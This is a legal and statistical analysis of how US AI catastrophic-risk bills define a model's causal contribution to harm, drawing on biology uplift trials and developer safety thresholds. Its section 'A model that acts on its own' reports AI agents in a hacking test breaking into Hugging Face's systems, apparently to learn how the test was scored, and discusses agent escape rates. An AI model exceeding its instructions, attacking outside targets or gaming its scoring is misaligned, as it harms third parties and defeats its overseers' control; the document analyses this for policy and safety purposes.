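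The new phrase might reopen the dispute about rival models. The bill's exclusion for public information, like California's, does not count another foundation model as a public source. The clause on weapons has no such restriction, so a developer could argue that help anyone can get from a free chatbot is "publicly available" and does not count. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the restriction in the exclusion with almost no effect.

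The bill uses the same definition for four purposes:

- **Duties.** Large developers have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The very largest also have to hire a licensed verifier, which judges whether they have reduced the risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it.
- **Immunity.** Victims generally can't sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophic risk that materialises from a model it assessed.
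- **Suspension.** The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- **State laws.** States can't impose new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk.

Courts normally give a defined term one meaning throughout a statute. If a judge read "materially contribute" broadly so that the Secretary could stop a dangerous model, the same reading would protect verifiers from more lawsuits and override more state rules.

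The immunity has a broad causal link, covering losses "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" the disaster. The exception for wilful misconduct is much narrower, covering only death or serious physical injury that the misconduct "proximately caused". The victim also has to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. SB 3444 likewise has a narrower causal link for its exception than for its protection. The immunity doesn't extend to developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, which presumably include tort law.

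The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is poorly drafted. A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a released model that carries such a chance presents the risk now. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend any model with a catastrophic risk, even if the verifier had found that the model's benefits outweighed that risk. Congress is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably require evidence that the harm itself was close.

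An emergency order lasts 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew a final one. According to Trahan's office, these orders are the only way any federal actor can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A broad reading of the definition would therefore strengthen the Commerce Department and weaken every other agency. If a danger falls outside the definition, though, other agencies can still use whatever powers they have. The reported version of Anthropic's draft would not allow this. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

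Incident reporting depends much less on the causal link. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary first published on the Canary Institute's blog, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. The theft of a model would be reportable within 72 hours even if the thief never used it, whereas the state laws require a report only once the theft results in a death or an injury. The commentary also notes that only verifiers have a duty to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, and that only about five companies would need a verifier.

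### Other federal proposals

On 7 October, Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them. A loose causal link would work against developers in this bill too. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks on the same day.

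Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl's sources, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early November. The FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Bills that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own bills, including one on company liability.

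### One attack under a duty, a shield and a suspension power

The trained chemist in the earlier example would have been ready to attack a railway station in October without any help. In April, a developer finds in testing that its new model gives trained chemists expert advice that nobody has published. The advice saves them about four months, but it doesn't help anyone who would otherwise have failed. The developer releases the model in May. In June, the chemist carries out the attack and seriously injures 200 people. The next day, the police learn that a second chemist has been using the model for the same purpose and is nearly ready.

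Each provision depends on whether saving four months is enough for the causal link. It probably is under "materially contribute" but is debatable under "materially enabled". The table treats each text as if it were in force on its own.

| Provision | If four months is enough | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess risk (SB 53), April | The developer must assess and disclose the risk | The developer may leave it out |
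| Power to suspend (FRONTIER Act), June | Commerce may restrict the model | Commerce may not use this power |
| Power to suspend (Anthropic's draft, as reported), June | No power, because the weapon is chemical | No power |
| Developer's shield (SB 3444), at trial | The developer is protected unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | The lawsuit goes ahead |
| Verifier's immunity (FRONTIER Act), at trial | The verifier is protected unless its misconduct was wilful | The lawsuit goes ahead |

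In its April assessment, the developer would want to say that saving a determined chemist four months is immaterial because the chemist would succeed anyway. At trial, to limit its liability under SB 3444, it would have to argue that its model materially enabled a massacre, and the victims' lawyers could quote the assessment against it.

The victims could easily show that the model was a but-for cause of their injuries, because different people would have been on the platform in October. But if the model caused their injuries, the shield applies. To avoid it, they would have to argue that a "critical harm" is a type of event, and that an attack of this type would have happened without the model. The developer could have used the same argument in April to leave the risk out of its assessment.

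## What uplift evidence can show under each wording

In the railway station example, the developer knew that its model would save a trained chemist about four months. Real developers rarely know a model's effect so precisely. They estimate it with uplift trials, in which researchers give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how well both groups do the same task. The same trial result can meet one bill's wording but not another's.

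### Difference, ratio and attributable fraction

Here, p0 is the chance of a harm without the model and p1 is the chance with it. They can also be the chances of completing a step towards a harm, such as growing a cell culture.

- The risk difference, p1 − p0, is the extra chance that the model adds.
- The risk ratio, RR = p1/p0, is how many times likelier the model makes the harm.
- The attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, is the share of harms among people with the model that would not have occurred without it.

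| Case | Without the model | With it | Difference | Ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chemist whose odds improve | 50% | 80% | 30 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.375 |
| A very rare disaster | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9 in 10 million | 10 | 0.9 |
| A likelier disaster | 1% | 1.2% | 2 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

If the very rare disaster happens, the model was probably a but-for cause, because nine out of ten such disasters would not have occurred without it. If the likelier disaster happens, the model in the third row probably made no difference, yet that model adds more than 2,000 times as much risk. If each disaster would kill 1,000 people, the model adds about 0.0009 expected deaths in the rare case and two in the likelier case.

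A court therefore needs the ratio to decide what caused a particular disaster, while a developer needs the difference, along with the size of the harm and the model's benefits, to decide whether releasing a model poses an unreasonable risk. The developer in the third row could do much more damage than the one in the second and still win most lawsuits that depended on but-for causation.

The spring version of SB 1047 covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, but it didn't specify whether the difference was relative or absolute. A rare disaster could be ten times harder to cause without the model and still be almost impossible with it.

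### When the fraction is a probability of causation

The attributable fraction describes a group, but a victim's lawyer wants to know the probability that the model was a but-for cause of one attack. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that these are equal if two assumptions hold. The first is no confounding, meaning that people who use the model don't otherwise differ from non-users in ways that affect their chances of success. The second is monotonicity, meaning that the model never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it.

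Random assignment deals with confounding inside an uplift trial, but real attackers choose their own tools, so confounding can remain outside it. Monotonicity, the assumption that access to a model never causes someone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, is harder to defend because models sometimes give bad advice. If that assumption fails, the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the probability that a successful attack would have failed without the model.

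The chemist's 37.5 percent is exact only if the model misleads nobody who would have succeeded without it. But of 100 chemists like him, the model might help all 50 who would have failed to succeed, and mislead 20 of the 50 who would have succeeded anyway into failing. Then 80 would succeed, 50 of them (62.5 percent) because of the model. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so the probability could be anywhere from 37.5 to 62.5 percent.

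*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the general formula for such limits. The probability of causation is above one half whenever the ratio is above 2, but it can also be above one half when the ratio is lower. Dawid and his colleagues sympathise with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts that probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

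Some courts have nevertheless used 2 as a threshold. According to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" in litigation over silicone breast implants. Tian and Pearl call the practice conservative, because meeting the threshold is more than enough and a plaintiff who misses it may still be right. Plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so they lose when the evidence leaves causation uncertain.

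Knowing more about the attacker can narrow that range. In one of Dawid and colleagues' numerical examples, applied here to weapons, a model doubles the overall success rate from 18 to 36 percent. Half the users are beginners, whose rate rises from 12 to 60 percent, and half are experienced, whose rate falls from 24 to 12 percent because they trust bad advice. If the police establish that the attacker was a beginner, the probability that the model was a but-for cause is at least 80 percent. If he was experienced, the minimum from the trial is zero. Evidence about the attacker's training could therefore matter more than a larger trial.

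### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked four hours a day over eight weeks.

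The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants handled a laboratory virus carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein, not a dangerous pathogen. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

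| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (just short of statistical significance) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence. The estimate for a typical task comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted afterwards, because too few people finished for the planned comparison to show much. They had designed the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

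The observed result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference. There were also signs that they helped. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

For a typical task, the estimated ratio of 1.42 gives an attributable fraction of about 0.3. The fraction is 0.62 at the top of the interval and negative at the bottom. A negative fraction would mean that the models hindered novices more than they helped. The interval therefore leaves open whether a novice who completed a task with AI help would probably have failed without it.

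### The trial under the three wordings

Under "significantly more difficult", a developer that treated a doubling of a novice's chances as significant could not have relied on this trial for the exemption, because the interval extends beyond 2. The trial also did not examine expert fine-tuning, which the spring text required developers to allow for. But the researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions, so their setup suits a legal test under which safeguards could hardly count.

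A regulator could not have used the same numbers to show that the models were hazardous, because the interval also includes no effect. The result would have depended on who had the burden of proof. A developer that wanted the exemption had that burden, so uncertainty counted against it.

Under "materially enabled", the uncertainty mostly weakens the state's case instead. Before release, a developer could have cited the main result as a reason to think the remaining risk was reasonable, and the Attorney General would have needed better evidence to persuade a court otherwise. After an attack, the state's lawyer would have had an estimate of 0.3 from a different task, with limits too wide to settle the question. The chat logs would have mattered far more. On the loosest reading, where any help that is more than trivial counts, the six days saved on cell culture might have been enough for that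 step.

"Materially contribute" does not require proof that the attacker would have failed without the model, or a particular level of confidence. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further. That reasonably supports the claim that the models contributed to laboratory work. It falls well short of showing a catastrophic risk under the state laws, which also requires expert-level assistance with a weapon. On the DNA assembly task, the models frequently proposed wrong sequences and reagents, which is far from expert-level help.

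A developer writing a risk assessment after the trial was published in February 2026 could have cited it in good faith to support a conclusion of low risk for models of that generation, but could not fairly have reported that the trial found the models gave no help.

### Newer evidence

Results on computer-based tasks look quite different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

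If 4.16 is read as a ratio of success rates, the attributable fraction is about 0.76, so most of the correct answers from people using the models would not have existed without them. But answering test questions correctly doesn't show that someone could produce a working culture. The models alone also often scored higher than the novices using them, so a trial with novices can understate how much a model can help someone who knows how to use it.

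Wrong advice may explain part of the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the Cambridge trial. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

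The joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. That weakens any argument that uses the 2025 result to show that current models are safe. It doesn't establish that current models would produce a large effect, because no one in the trial used them. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest.

The reanalysis is also relevant to the monotonicity assumption, because a participant who followed a model's wrong recommendation might have chosen correctly with a textbook. If that happened even occasionally, the attributable fraction understates how often successful participants would have failed without the models.

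Earlier studies of planning found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people that found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. A much larger planning study in 2026 quantified "material".

### Amazon's definition of "material uplift"

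*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants had some basic scientific education, though those given the nuclear task needed none. Each wrote a plan for an imaginary mass-casualty attack or, in the nuclear case, for smuggling material. One group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, a second had only a search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

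The researchers counted uplift as material if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and equaled at least 10 percent of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for those who improved an existing one.

Only the radiological plans passed, but in all four fields the experts rated a substantial share of the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's, from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. SB 53 also separates the quality of the help from its effect, requiring both "expert-level assistance" and a material contribution to the harm. On these results, the model would have given expert-level help in every field, but the evidence that it improved people's plans was strong enough only in the radiological field.

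The 10 percent rule is clear, but it would be a poor legal standard. Applied to probabilities, it sets the threshold at ten percentage points. A model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 2 to 11 percent would fall just short, even though the attributable fraction would be 0.82 and almost anyone would consider the nine-point increase an unreasonable risk. The rule also treats a gain in the completeness of one stage of a plan as equivalent to the same proportional gain in the chance of mass death.

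Gupta and colleagues stress that nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about whether they would succeed. In response to the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and a second round of tests found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. Companies can test and adjust models this way before release, and a rule written in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

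### How other developers argue that a threshold is uncrossed

Most thresholds have no such numbers. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical and biological weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards (reports that developers publish about new models). The word "significantly" is as open to interpretation here as it was in SB 1047's spring test.

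Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is a sensible shortcut if the judgement about that earlier model was sound and it is already in use with adequate safeguards. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois compare a model with information the public can get without any foundation model, not with another model.

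A second argument is that a model lacks the ability the threshold describes. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. But it placed the model below CB-2 because the model could not functionally replace rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company held this view "with some uncertainty". It had classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

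For a lawyer, the finding that the model has reached CB-1 matters more than the finding that it hasn't reached CB-2. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't distinguish known weapons from new ones, so a model that gives expert-level help with an old nerve agent can create a catastrophic risk under the statute even if it can't help invent a new one. A developer can point to safeguards that reduce the chance of misuse, but it can't rely only on the fact that the model hasn't reached CB-2.

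Developers also describe the amount of uplift in words. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5's uplift of people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons "limited", again with stated uncertainty, and judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. These phrases are useful for ranking models, but outsiders can't tell from them how many extra attacks the company expects or would accept.

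Outsiders have trouble checking the judgements too. The review group MCNAIR examined the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and criticised its dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the group knew of dated from the May card for Opus 4.8. According to *Section 2*, from the same set of notes on the company's cards, the February 2026 version of the company's policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, partly because its models now max out many of the concrete tests.

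Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

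The state laws require large developers to describe their thresholds but not to quantify them. A framework could therefore comply even if its term "material uplift" is no more precise than the statute's "materially contribute". Stelling and colleagues read only companies' written commitments, so some companies may have more exact internal rules.

### The control group and the legal baseline

The Cambridge researchers blocked known AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries on search pages, but four of the 76 members still reported occasional use. Such use makes a model look less helpful than it is. If a task has a 10 percent success rate without AI and 30 percent with it, the true ratio is 3. If a quarter of the control group uses AI anyway, the group's success rate rises to 15 percent and the measured ratio falls to 2. The attributable fraction then drops from 0.67 to 0.5,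 which could defeat a causation claim that would otherwise succeed.

Blocking the control group from using AI gives the right baseline under the laws now in force, because they don't treat any foundation model as a public source. Under SB 1047, a developer would also have needed a third group using models too small or cheap to be covered, because the bill allowed those models in the comparison. The Cambridge trial had no such group, so it probably overstated uplift relative to that bill's baseline.

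Some developers now compare their models with a rival's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another company's open-weight model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the difference came from three people.

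The developer used the result to judge the marginal risk of releasing Beam. That use is fair, as far as a result from 20 people can support it, because an attacker can already download Kimi K3. The result doesn't establish what Beam adds beyond a library and a search engine, which is closer to the question under SB 53. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at release does not determine how much harm an open model could eventually cause, since others may fine-tune it, and recommends new tests after material changes.

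### Novices, experts and single steps

The trials mostly recruit novices because they are easier to find and their tasks are easier to score, but none of the laws limits the definition to novices. The trained chemist who saved four months already knew his field, so the Cambridge trial, which tested beginners at unfamiliar work, gives little idea of how much he gained. In a post published by the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to design, but he wants researchers to begin piloting them now.

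Expertise could raise or lower the measured uplift, because an expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions but also needs less help. Some specialists doubt that inexperience is much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

Completing one step also leaves an attacker far short of causing a catastrophe. The Cambridge trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it treated the tasks separately. Multiplying the gains from separate steps can overstate the gain for the whole sequence. If a model makes each of three steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the steps are independent, the whole sequence becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But the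 same capable people tend to succeed at every step, and the model may not help with the most difficult one. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Trials also don't measure whether a model leads more people to attempt an attack, because researchers tell the participants to attempt the task. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 1.2 percent. The expected number of successes rises from 0.10 to 0.12 a year. If the model also makes an attack look feasible enough that twenty people try, the expected number is 0.24. The trial would measure a 1.2-fold increase in success, while the expected number of successful attacks had risen 2.4-fold.

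According to METR's post, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are reliable, and relying on the quicker tests in between. That works for models on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but not for releases it can't reverse. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and METR names skilled staff as the main shortage.

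### A model that acts on its own

An uplift trial tests how much a model helps a person do something, so it doesn't measure what models do on their own. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A separate METR investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

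Nobody had asked the agents to help attack Hugging Face, so there was no attacker whose chances the researchers could have measured with and without them. If the comparison is with a world in which OpenAI never ran the agents, the risk without the model is zero, because this intrusion would not have happened. The risk ratio is then infinite and the attributable fraction is 1. This comparison establishes causation but doesn't measure how large the risk is, because both values would be the same whether such intrusions occurred in one test out of ten or one out of a million.

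A trial with novices might have shown that the model made people better hackers, but it would not have shown that agents would choose a target outside the test either.

The useful evidence is how often agents exceed their instructions, whether the barriers around them hold, and how much damage they could do if the barriers failed. Detecting rare behaviour takes many tests. If 1,000 independent runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. A company that ran a million agents under the same conditions could not rule out about 3,000 escapes. Agents may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

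The state laws fit this kind of harm better than SB 1047's spring test because they cover the developer's own "use" of a model and count autonomous conduct separately from assistance. No such harm has yet come close to their casualty and damage thresholds. For biological weapons, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project on its own. A forecast of such a catastrophe has to rely on smaller incidents and deliberate tests.

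### Evidence and doubt under each wording

The table gives the most plausible reading of each text. The last column shows who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Wording | Baseline | What must be shown | Evidence that would do it | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Significantly more difficult" (SB 1047, spring 2024) | Everything except covered models; from June, exempt covered models too | No significant gain for any plausible attacker, with a safety margin | Large trials with novices and experts, using a model without safeguards and after fine-tuning, whose intervals stay below the threshold | The developer, which loses the exemption |
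| "Caused or materially enabled", before release (SB 1047, final text) | What attackers could do otherwise, including with public information from outside covered models | An unreasonable risk that the model will enable a critical harm | Estimates of the risk difference, with the planned safeguards in place | The Attorney General in court, though the developer must document its tests |
| "Caused or materially enabled", after an attack | What this attacker would probably have done without the model | On the but-for reading, that he would probably have failed | Chat logs and records of his skills; a ratio above 2 among similar people | The state |
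| "Materially contribute" (California, New York and Illinois) | Public information in a similar form, from a source other than a foundation model | A foreseeable and material risk of a listed harm | Trials whose control group has no AI, expert ratings of the help, and estimates of misuse | The developer makes the first judgement; the state must prove a statement false or misleading |
| The same wording, for a model acting alone | The developer's conduct, with no human attacker to compare | A foreseeable and material risk from autonomous crime or loss of control | Rates of unauthorised behaviour over many runs, and tests of containment | As in the row above |
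| "Caused or materially enabled" as a shield (Illinois SB 3444, not enacted) | What would have happened without the model | That the model enabled the disaster | The same logs and ratios, now in the developer's favour | Probably the developer, which claims the protection |
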